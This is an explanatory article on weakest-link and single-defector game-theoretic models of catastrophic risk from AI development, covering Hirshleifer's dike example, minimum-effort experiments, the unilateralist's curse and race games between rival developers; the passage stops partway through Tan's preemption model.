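# Weakest-link and single-defector models of catastrophic risk in AI development

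## What does it mean for one actor to be able to destroy a good that all share?

A weakest-link good is a shared good whose level depends on the smallest contribution any actor makes. The standard example is a sea wall, which protects the town behind it only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Economists have studied such goods since the 1980s, and the idea has spread from flood defence to computer security and, more recently, to AI development. In a single-defector model, which applies the idea to disaster, one actor's failure to hold back is enough to cause, or to risk, a catastrophe for everyone.

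Much of the current interest in these models comes from competition between AI developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one obstacle, which is that each firm may think a rival will press ahead if it slows down. Restraint here means accepting slower or more limited development for safety, and defection means going ahead while others hold back. The models are used to study when restraint can last among self-interested actors.

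### Games, payoffs and public goods

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as a company deciding whether to release a product. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. For example, a farmer who gains 2 from a dry field and spends 1 keeping it dry has a payoff of 1.

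A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, so driving on the left is an equilibrium. Driving on the right is one too, so a game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

A public good is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The standard problem with public goods is free-riding, in which each person would like the others to contribute. Blomquist and colleagues expect the same problem with AI safety, because a company bears the cost of its safety measures alone while everyone benefits.

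How bad the free-riding gets depends on how the separate contributions combine.

### The island and its dikes

Until the early 1980s, economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules fit other cases. He illustrated this with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so the height of that dike determines how well everyone is protected.

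Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the individual contributions and X for the amount of the good available to all. Hirshleifer's rules are then:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, since a tonne is a tonne whoever saves it.
- Minimum, or weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), as with the dikes.
- Maximum, or best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Econ Focus, in *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), gives the interception of an asteroid, where one success protects everybody.

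Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original article, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. A weight of one on every contribution gives the sum, while a weight of one on the smallest and zero on the rest gives the weakest link. Weights in between describe mixed cases, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count.

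Hirshleifer expected people to supply weakest-link goods better than ordinary ones. A small example shows why. Suppose two islanders, A and B, can each build a dike at a cost of 1, and each gains 2 if both build and nothing otherwise. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, takes these payoffs from a textbook of which Hirshleifer was co-author (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

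| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A does not build | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to build, A does best to build too, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A cannot free-ride, because A also loses the good if it stops contributing.

Under the sum rule, by contrast, each contribution still costs 1 but brings 0.75 to each islander, whatever the other does. If both contributed, each would gain 0.5. But a contributor gets back only 0.75 of the 1 it spends, so neither islander has a reason to contribute, and they end up without the good.

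The contrast between the sum rule and the minimum rule sharpens as the group grows, as Varian shows for n identical people in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Under the sum rule, one person provides an extra unit and all n benefit, so someone who counts only the private gain provides too little, and the shortfall grows with n. Under the minimum rule, an extra metre of protection requires an extra metre from everybody. Since everyone who benefits also contributes, each person's private comparison of cost and benefit matches the community's. With identical people, the best equilibrium is therefore also the best outcome for the group at any group size.

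In a weakest-link system, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the level of reliability for everyone. Varian finds that these systems become less reliable as members join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant to contribute.

The table also shows the other Nash equilibrium, in which nobody builds. If A expects B not to build, A does best not to build either. Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that in the general version any common height is an equilibrium, from zero up to the height that the least willing islander would choose. Hirshleifer thought people would settle on the highest of these, since everyone prefers it. He argued that if the islanders build one after another and can see each other's work, the first knows that the next will match a reasonable height, which rules out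 the poor equilibria. Cornes and Hartley remark that experiments have not supported his prediction that people would settle on the best equilibrium.

Brooks raises a different objection, which is that an islander can build a dike around his own plot, including the inland side. If two owners split a square island in half, he must build a wall three side lengths long instead of two. That costs more, but his safety no longer depends on his neighbour. So the islanders' safety is shared, and Anarchia is a weakest-link case, only if private protection is impossible or too expensive. In models of global catastrophe, private protection is impossible by assumption, so whatever ruins one player ruins them all.

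### From the lowest dike to the most reckless developer

The step from dikes to dangerous technology is to turn the minimum round. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each developer i choose a level xᵢ, which for AI might measure how much the system may do on its own. A higher level makes for a stronger product and a greater danger. Somewhere there is a danger threshold, at an unknown position, and catastrophe follows if any developer reaches it. The probability of catastrophe is then

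risk = F(x_max), where x_max = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

and F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. Only the most reckless choice enters the formula.

Developer i's restraint can be defined as x̄ − xᵢ, where xᵢ is the developer's level of recklessness and x̄ is the highest possible level. The most reckless developer has the least restraint, so safety depends on the minimum restraint and is a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's sense. If four developers stay at recklessness level 3 and a fifth goes to level 8, the world faces the risk of level 8. It would face the same risk if the other four went down to level 1.

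Hirshleifer's optimism does not automatically apply to AI. A developer who is less careful than its rivals may gain an advantage over them, whereas an islander with a low dike gains nothing from his neighbours' higher ones. For this reason, Polborn combines the weakest-link model with a contest. Whether danger from AI depends on the least careful developer is a factual question that the weakest-link formula cannot settle, and other models use different formulas for the risk.

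### When only the winner counts

In a model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, teams race to be the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each of n competitors chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1, the competitor with the highest score wins, and cutting safety raises the chance of winning. The disaster, if it comes, comes from the winner's system:

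risk = 1 − s_w, where w is the winner.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reckless team that loses the race does no harm, but under Polborn's rule it could still ruin everyone. Polborn attributes this difference to what each model assumes about the technology. Armstrong and colleagues assume that once one group succeeds, all the others stop operating, while he assumes that every developer ends up with a working product.

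Race models differ in who suffers when an actor triggers a disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winning teams skipped safety precautions, but only the participants who took the risks lose their benefits. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each unsafe round moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but adds to its risk of a setback, which only the winner or tied winners can suffer. Both games model dangerous racing, but not the loss of a good that all share. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a misaligned system (one whose aims diverge from those of its makers) harms winner and loser alike. A single-defector model needs this shared harm, because a developer that could harm only itself would not threaten its rivals.

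### Many small chances

A further possibility is that every developer carries some risk of its own, and any one failure is enough. Let each of N developers have a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that a given developer avoids it is 1 − p. If the developers' fortunes are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

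risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 2%, the joint risk is 9.6% for 5 developers, 18.3% for 10 and 33.2% for 20. The risk grows with the number of developers, even though none of them is especially careless.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that one developer's failure or success carries no information about the others'. Developers who train their systems by similar methods may share the same hidden flaw, and then they tend to fail together or not at all. The joint risk is 2% if a common flaw ruins either all 20 developers or none, and 40% if no two failures ever coincide, because the individual chances then add up. A 2% risk for each developer is therefore compatible with any joint risk in that range, and the 33.2% figure assumes independence. The formula also holds p fixed as developers join, but p rises with N if a more crowded field makes everyone hurry, and it falls if one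 company's narrow escape frightens the rest into caution.

Under this rule, safety is an additive good in Hirshleifer's sense rather than a weakest-link one, because taking logarithms turns the product of the survival chances into a sum. Every developer's caution therefore helps a little. If ten developers each carry a 2% risk and one of them cuts its own to zero, the joint risk falls from 18.3% to 16.6%. Most of that benefit goes to others, so developers are again tempted to free-ride.

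To compare the rules, suppose three developers have systems that carry risks of 1%, 2% and 10%. For the winner's rule, suppose also that each developer is equally likely to win.

| | Most reckless actor | Winner alone | Independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 1%, 2% and 10% | 10% | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| The careful developer goes from 1% to 0 | 10% | 4.0% | 11.8% |
| The reckless developer goes from 10% to 2% | 2% | 1.7% | 4.9% |

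Reforming the most dangerous developer produces most of the benefit under every rule, but extra care by an already careful developer also helps under every rule except the first.

### Risk that builds up over time

The formulas so far treat catastrophe as a single draw. To follow a race as it unfolds, one needs the hazard rate: the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The condition matters, because a catastrophe that ends the game can happen only once. (Some models measure the hazard per unit of added capability instead. Polborn's hazard rate is the chance that a slight further loosening sets off the disaster, given that the present level is safe.)

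The survival probability is the chance of getting through a period without catastrophe. For a constant hazard rate λ over t years, it is e^(−λt). At a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is e^(−0.2), or 81.9%, which leaves an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. This is almost the same as the figure for ten developers at 2% each, because small chances accumulate across years in much the same way as they do across developers. If the hazard rate changes over time, its total over the period replaces λt.

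Fudenberg and Koh use this to express the idea that danger depends on how far capability has outrun safety. Two firms have capabilities A₁ and A₂, and X is the level up to which capability is safe, given the state of safety research and of institutions. The lead of capability over safety is

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X.

The hazard is zero while D is zero or below. Above zero, it is λ₀ + φ(D), where λ₀ is a possible jump as D crosses zero and φ never falls as the lead D grows. The hazard again depends on the maximum, so this too is a weakest-link rule. One firm racing ahead exposes both, and the other firm's restraint does not reduce the danger. A firm that trails behind adds no risk until it catches up, however fast it moves.

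The lead can also shrink, because safety (X) advances steadily. Suppose the frontier is 2 units above the safe level, safety gains half a unit a year, and each unit of lead adds a hazard of 1% a year. If both firms pause, safety catches up in four years. The hazard falls from 2% a year to zero over that period and adds up to 4%, which gives a 3.9% chance of catastrophe. If the firms keep racing at one unit a year, the lead grows to 4 units over the same four years. The hazard then adds up to 12%, which gives an 11.3% chance of catastrophe, and it is still rising at the end.

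A pause does not remove the risk at once, because the capabilities that created it still exist. How much a pause achieves depends on whether anything lowers the hazard in the meantime. In one variant of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the hazard stays permanently at the level set by the most advanced technology reached, even after the last firm stops. Stopping there keeps the yearly risk from growing, but that risk accumulates over the years, and the probability of eventual catastrophe approaches 100%.

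## Why can restraint fail even when every actor wants it?

The risk formulas above take each developer's choice as given. A developer may act recklessly to gain an edge over its rivals. Restraint can also fail among actors who have no conflict of interest. Each may want to hold back but go ahead because it doubts that the others will hold back. Or one of them may misjudge the danger and go ahead because it believes this will benefit everyone.

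### The minimum-effort game

Economists study doubt about others with the minimum-effort game, which puts a price on contributions to a weakest-link good. Each of n players chooses an effort eᵢ, a whole number from 1 to 7, without knowing what the others choose. Player i then receives

a · min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b · eᵢ + c, with a > b > 0.

Every player gains *a* for each unit of the lowest effort in the group and loses *b* for each unit of their own effort. The constant *c* keeps the payoffs from going negative. If effort stands for restraint, *a* is what one more step of shared safety is worth to a developer, and *b* is the profit the developer gives up by taking that step.

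The best-known version comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, who set a at $0.20, b at $0.10 and c at $0.60. For three of the seven effort levels, the payoffs are:

| Player's own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
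| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

As with the height of the dikes, every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose everyone chooses 4 and earns $1.00. A player who goes up to 5 pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, since the lowest effort in the group is still 4. A player who goes down to 3 saves 10 cents on effort but loses 20 cents because the group's minimum falls to 3. The same holds at every other level, so the game has seven of these equilibria, in which each player earns from $0.70 to $1.30.

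Every player prefers the equilibrium where all choose effort 7, because everyone earns more there than in any other equilibrium (game theorists call it payoff-dominant). But effort 7 is also the riskiest choice. It earns only $0.10 if one other player chooses effort 1, while effort 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do.

Risk dominance compares equilibria when players are unsure what others will do. In a two-player game with two matching equilibria, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to someone who is equally likely to choose either. When two players choose between efforts 7 and 1, effort 7 earns $1.30 if the other player also chooses 7 and $0.10 if not. That averages $0.70, the same as effort 1 earns, because b is half of a. With a third player, effort 1 is better. If each of the two others chooses 7 half of the time, both do so only a quarter of the time, and the average payoff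 from effort 7 drops to $0.40. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) studied groups of 8 and 24 with the same payoffs, and in those groups the lowest effort risk-dominates every other equilibrium.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore lead to opposite choices in a large group. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed both concepts, gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects effort 7.

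### How much trust does restraint require?

A yes-or-no version of the game shows why size matters so much. Suppose that the payoffs are those of the two islanders: restraint costs each actor 1 and brings 2 if everyone holds back, but nothing otherwise. An actor who thinks that each of the n − 1 others will hold back with probability p, independently of the rest, expects

2p^(n−1) − 1

from restraint, and 0 from going ahead. Restraint pays if p^(n−1) is at least one half, which means that p must be at least (1/2)^(1/(n−1)).

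| Number of actors | Trust needed in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 92.6% |
| 16 | 95.5% |

In a group of 16, an actor who thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold back sees only a 21% chance that all 15 will, and so goes ahead. If the others reason the same way, all 16 defect and confirm each other's doubts, even though each would have preferred joint restraint.

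Reducing the burden of restraint lowers the trust actors need in each other, but by less in a large group. If restraint means giving up a tenth of what full compliance is worth, the trust each actor needs in each of the others falls to 10% in a pair and only to 85.8% in a group of 16.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the others decide independently. If they all react to the same public event, so that either all of them hold back or none do, a 50% chance that they hold back is enough at any group size. One signal that everyone watches may therefore achieve more than 15 separate private assurances.

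### What small errors about the payoffs do

The calculation above takes the level of trust as an input. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way to derive it. In their model, which they called a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. That error can be enough to select one equilibrium out of several.

Let restraint cost 1 as before, and let v be its value to each actor if everyone holds back. Each of two actors has its own estimate of v. The argument then proceeds by steps:

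1. An actor whose estimate is below 1 goes ahead, because even full compliance would not cover the cost.
2. An actor whose estimate is just above 1 has to ask what the other one sees. The other's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, the other probably goes ahead. Restraint would then bring in about 1 half of the time, at a certain cost of 1. So this actor goes ahead too.
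3. Everyone now knows that an actor with an estimate slightly above 1 also goes ahead. The same reasoning therefore applies to somebody whose estimate is a little higher still.

With two actors, the unravelling stops at v = 2, where half of v covers the cost. With n actors, the one at the edge has a 1 in n chance of holding the lowest estimate, which is the only case in which all the others hold back, so the unravelling continues up to v = n. By this reasoning, ten actors will hold back only if joint restraint is worth more than ten times its cost, even though they would all gain from it whenever it is worth more than its cost.

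Showing that actors choose restraint when its value v is above n requires the further assumption that, at some very high v, an actor would hold back even if nobody else did. The same argument then works downwards from that value and meets the upward argument at v = n, which leaves a single equilibrium. The assumption fails in a strict weakest-link game because one actor's restraint achieves nothing if nobody else holds back. Joint defection therefore remains an equilibrium however valuable restraint is.

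Real people do not follow this chain of reasoning closely. In *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, uncertainty about the number of players affected behaviour more than small private errors about the payoffs, and behaviour was also closer to the relevant theory when the number of players was uncertain. The condition v = n is better read as a measure of how quickly the problem grows with group size than as a forecast.

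### What happened in the laboratory

Van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University play the minimum-effort game. The students could not talk. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group, and at the end they received their total earnings in cash.

In Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's experiment, the students' first choices of effort varied widely. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort in all seven groups was 1 (Weber, *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*). Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing effort 1 (Crawford 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*). By then nobody could earn more than $0.70 in a round, although all of them could have earned $1.30.

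The students did understand the game. When the experimenters made effort free by setting b to zero, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Pairs drawn from the same students did far better. When partners stayed together, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs after every round, choices showed no clear trend, so having only two players was not enough without repeated contact.

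Weber collected the results of several such experiments, all with effort levels from 1 to 7. The table gives the share of groups whose lowest effort in the fifth round was the best or the worst possible:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
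| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A third player already makes a great difference.

Crawford explains the contrast by the number of people who must switch to low effort before it becomes the better choice. His game has two effort levels and the same payoffs as the yes-or-no game above. When a large population meets in random pairs, high effort remains the better choice until half of the population has switched to low effort. When the whole population plays one game together, a single switch makes low effort better for everybody. So high effort by everyone is an equilibrium in the large group, but one player's mistake or experiment is enough to upset it.

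This effect of large numbers depends on the payoff rule. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games in which the payoff depended on the group's median effort. Groups of nine almost always settled at the first round's median. Effort did not fall to the lowest level, because one low choice hardly changes a median.

The players in these experiments were students who played for small sums and could not communicate, whereas AI developers can talk, sign contracts and watch each other for years. The results are therefore strong evidence about groups that must coordinate without those tools, but weaker evidence about companies or states.

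### How experimenters restored coordination

Weber observed that most large organisations were once small. He had two students play for several rounds, then added others, nearly always one at a time and on a schedule that everyone knew, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen all the earlier results. When these groups first played at full size, the lowest effort was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in another three, and had fallen to 1 in the remaining three. In all five groups that began with twelve members, the lowest effort fell to 1 at some point.

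Newcomers needed to know the group's history. In three further sessions they had not seen the earlier results, and each group's minimum effort had fallen to 1 by the time it had eight members. The evidence for growth is modest, however, because with so few groups, the advantage over those that started large is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People also find it hard to judge the right pace. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants decide as managers when to add members, and all four went too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and brought groups of twelve to minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

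Bonuses also work. Brandts and Cooper (2006) let groups fail under weak rewards for coordination, then raised the rewards. Coordination improved, and small increases helped as much as large ones. When the experimenters later cut the rewards, the groups mostly kept to the higher effort, whereas the students in Texas relapsed as soon as effort became costly again. Group size may explain the difference, since Brandts and Cooper used groups of four.

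Riedl and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that communication and leadership reliably helped only very small groups, with mixed results in somewhat larger ones. In a large group, a message has to convince every member, and each member also has to believe that it convinced all the others.

The most complete success came from letting people choose their partners. Riedl and colleagues had groups of 8 and 24 play 30 rounds, in which two people interacted only if both agreed to. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their own partners and rose with the number of partners, so isolated players earned less. Groups of both sizes quickly reached effort 7, with everyone interacting with everyone else, whereas groups that could not choose partners drifted towards low effort. Total earnings were 40% to 60% higher with the choice. In the early rounds, high-effort players shut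 out low-effort players, who then raised their effort to get back in. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result when players could leave their groups and groups could merge.

Partner choice works poorly against a shared catastrophe. In the laboratory, it works because players who are shut out can no longer lower the others' payoffs. But a reckless developer outside an agreement still sets the risk for everyone inside it. Weber's method has the same limit, since the students waiting to join could do no harm. Exclusion could still serve as a punishment if it took away something, such as access to trade, that was worth more to the defector than what it gained by defecting. Like a bonus, it would then work by changing the payoff from restraint.

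### The unilateralist's curse

All these remedies address doubt about whether others will hold back. They don't stop an actor who sincerely believes that going ahead is best for everyone, because such an actor would go ahead even if it knew the others would hold back.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem, with the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one example. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen, expecting little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

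In their model, each of N actors is able to carry out some act, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The act has a true value V* for the common good, which nobody knows. Each actor forms an estimate, equal to V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The actors have no selfish motives, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, meaning that F(x) is the chance of an error no greater than x, then a single actor proceeds with a harmful act with probability

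p = 1 − F(−V*),

and, by the formula for independent accidents, at least one of N does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that the true value is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to lie further above the truth in a larger group, even though the average estimate becomes more accurate. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth.

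Actors can misjudge even an act as bad as a global catastrophe, because the risk of error depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of their estimates. With a true value of −2 and the same errors, at least one of five actors proceeds only 11% of the time. If the errors also double, the figure returns to 58%. The curse is therefore strongest where informed people disagree widely about the danger. Shared mistakes weaken it, as they do with accidents. Five actors with identical errors go ahead 16% of the time, the same as a single actor.

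The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block a joint project. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the UN Security Council. Suppose an agreement to hold back has a true value of +1 and needs the consent of five states. If each state independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the agreement harmful, it fails 58% of the time.

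Honest misjudgement can also make actors doubt each other. If a careful actor in the yes-or-no game faces five others, each with a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that all five hold back is only 42%. That is below the 50% needed to make restraint worthwhile. The careful actor then has reason to go ahead as well, even though it has judged the danger correctly and trusts everyone's intentions.

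### Remedies for honest misjudgement

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. An actor in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, but they may still disagree, as people often do after hearing the same facts. They also may not know who the other actors are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share.

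Each actor can correct its own estimate without communicating with the others. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others have decided against acting, so it should estimate the act's probable value given that everyone else has judged it harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. A lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above 0. If there are two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, above 1. In practice, people can rarely make such calculations, which also require knowing roughly how many others could act.

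The actors can also keep their opinions but let the group decide what to do. The group might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or appoint one member to decide. American microbiologists took this approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on safety guidelines. If a vote is impossible, an actor can try to imagine the result.

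The model makes it possible to compare such rules. The table takes five actors with the same errors as before and gives the probability that an act goes ahead:

| Rule | Harmful act (true value −1) | Beneficial act (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One appointed member decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

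A majority vote stops most harmful acts and blocks few beneficial ones. Requiring unanimity stops nearly all harmful acts but also blocks more than half of the beneficial ones. That may still be acceptable if the harm is a catastrophe and the benefit is an ordinary product.

### Objections to deferring to the group

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, people who acted against the consensus have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much scientific and social progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, so under the principle of conformity he should apparently have kept silent.

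Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong. A vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. And if past societies were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done good by pushing the other way, but it could still do harm where that deference has faded. They suspect it has faded in modern science, where originality brings prizes.

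The historical argument is also weaker for catastrophic acts than for ordinary ones, because nobody would have survived to record a unilateral act that killed everyone. A good record so far therefore cannot show that such acts are rare. But the replies do not show that deference is right in general. Whether it helps depends on whether a field already has too much caution or too little, which cannot be determined from the model.

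It is also difficult to decide who should vote. Counting only those able to act may bias the result, because some people who thought the act harmful will never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among AI developers, for instance, would leave out anyone who had decided against building advanced systems. But a vote among everyone affected would be much harder to organise. National laws do not solve the problem either if the act has worldwide effects, because the country that views it most favourably will be the most likely to permit it.

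Deference also works reliably only if every actor defers. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result. With the errors used above, a harmful project goes ahead 3.1% of the time if all five respect a majority vote, and 17% of the time if four respect it and the fifth follows only its own judgement.

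## Do two rivals who share a catastrophe face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem?

Unlike the islanders with their dikes, rival AI developers and states compete for a prize, even though a catastrophe would harm both winner and loser. Some analysts conclude that each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Others think each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

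### One game, four results

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide once whether to hold back or to race, without seeing the other's choice. (Rivals who can observe and respond to each other's choices have further options.) Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a catastrophe −1 to both. If both hold back, there is no risk of catastrophe and each gets ½. If only one races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p₁, and otherwise the one racing wins. If both race, a catastrophe occurs with probability p₂, and otherwise each is equally likely to win.

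A lone racer then expects (1 − p₁) − p₁, or 1 − 2p₁, while its rival expects −p₁. If both race, each expects (1 − p₂)/2 − p₂, or (1 − 3p₂)/2. With A's payoff first in each cell, the game is:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | ½, ½ | −p₁, 1 − 2p₁ |
| A races | 1 − 2p₁, −p₁ | (1 − 3p₂)/2, (1 − 3p₂)/2 |

Two comparisons determine what A should do:

- If B holds back, A does better to hold back too when ½ is more than 1 − 2p₁, which means that p₁ is above 25%.
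- If B races, A does better to race too when (1 − 3p₂)/2 is more than −p₁, which means that p₂ is below (1 + 2p₁)/3.

Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible games:

| p₁, p₂ | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30%, 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Coordination game |
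| 10%, 60% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Chicken |
| 30%, 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | Restraint is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.2, although both would have got 0.5 if they had held back. Neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something changes the payoffs, because each would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

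In the coordination game, as on the island, each side wants to do what the other does, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is 0.5q − 0.3(1 − q) from restraint and 0.4q − 0.1(1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better for A when q is above two thirds.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Applied to AI development, each rival prefers to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races. If neither randomises, then in equilibrium one races and the other holds back. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never hold back, and if both try this, they may both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

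At 30% and 80%, neither side needs trust or a treaty, since holding back is better even against a rival that races.

### How bad is catastrophe, and how good is restraint?

The 25% threshold depends on the values in the example. If a catastrophe costs D instead of 1, and joint restraint is worth R to each side, a side that expects its rival to hold back will do the same when

p₁ > (1 − R)/(1 + D).

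With R at ½, the threshold falls from 25% to 5% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9). Even if restraint merely preserves the present, at a value of 0, the threshold is only 10% for D = 9 and 1% for D = 99. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than victory is good can therefore see a coordination game even when the probability of disaster is fairly low.

The payoff from losing does not appear in this condition, because a lone racer has no competitor to lose to. Fear of defeat therefore cannot turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust that restraint requires. If losing is worth −1 instead of 0 in the game with risks of 30% and 40%, each side must be 86% sure that the other will show restraint, up from 67%.

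### When the catastrophe drops out

Now suppose that the rival will certainly race, and that a second racer adds no danger, so that p₁ and p₂ are both equal to p. A side that holds back expects −pD. A side that races expects (1 − p)/2 − pD. The catastrophe costs the same either way, and racing is better by

(1 − p)/2.

At a 40% risk, racing is better than holding back by 0.3 whether D is 1 or 1,000, because holding back gives up the chance of winning without reducing the danger.

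This cancellation applies only when the rival races. If the rival holds back, there is a risk only if A races, so the full harm from a catastrophe counts against racing. When D is large, the game with equal risks is therefore a coordination game: the cancellation explains why two rivals who are already racing may be unable to stop, but it doesn't force them to start.

It also requires the two risks to be exactly equal. If p₁ is 40% and p₂ is 41%, restraint is better even against a rival who races once D exceeds 29.5, because the extra percentage point of risk then outweighs the chance of winning.

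Whether the risks are equal depends on how the dangers combine. If only the most reckless developer matters, a second, equally reckless racer adds no risk, and the risks cancel completely. If each racer has its own independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the risk rises to 19% when both race. With D = 9, a side whose rival races then expects −0.9 from holding back and −1.3 from racing, so it should hold back. The weakest-link rule therefore makes racing the best response to a rival who races, however large the catastrophe.

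### Tan's "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance researcher, built the cancellation into a model of a race in continuous time in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system brings the leader a prize of V, while an unsafe one costs each state D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

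- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

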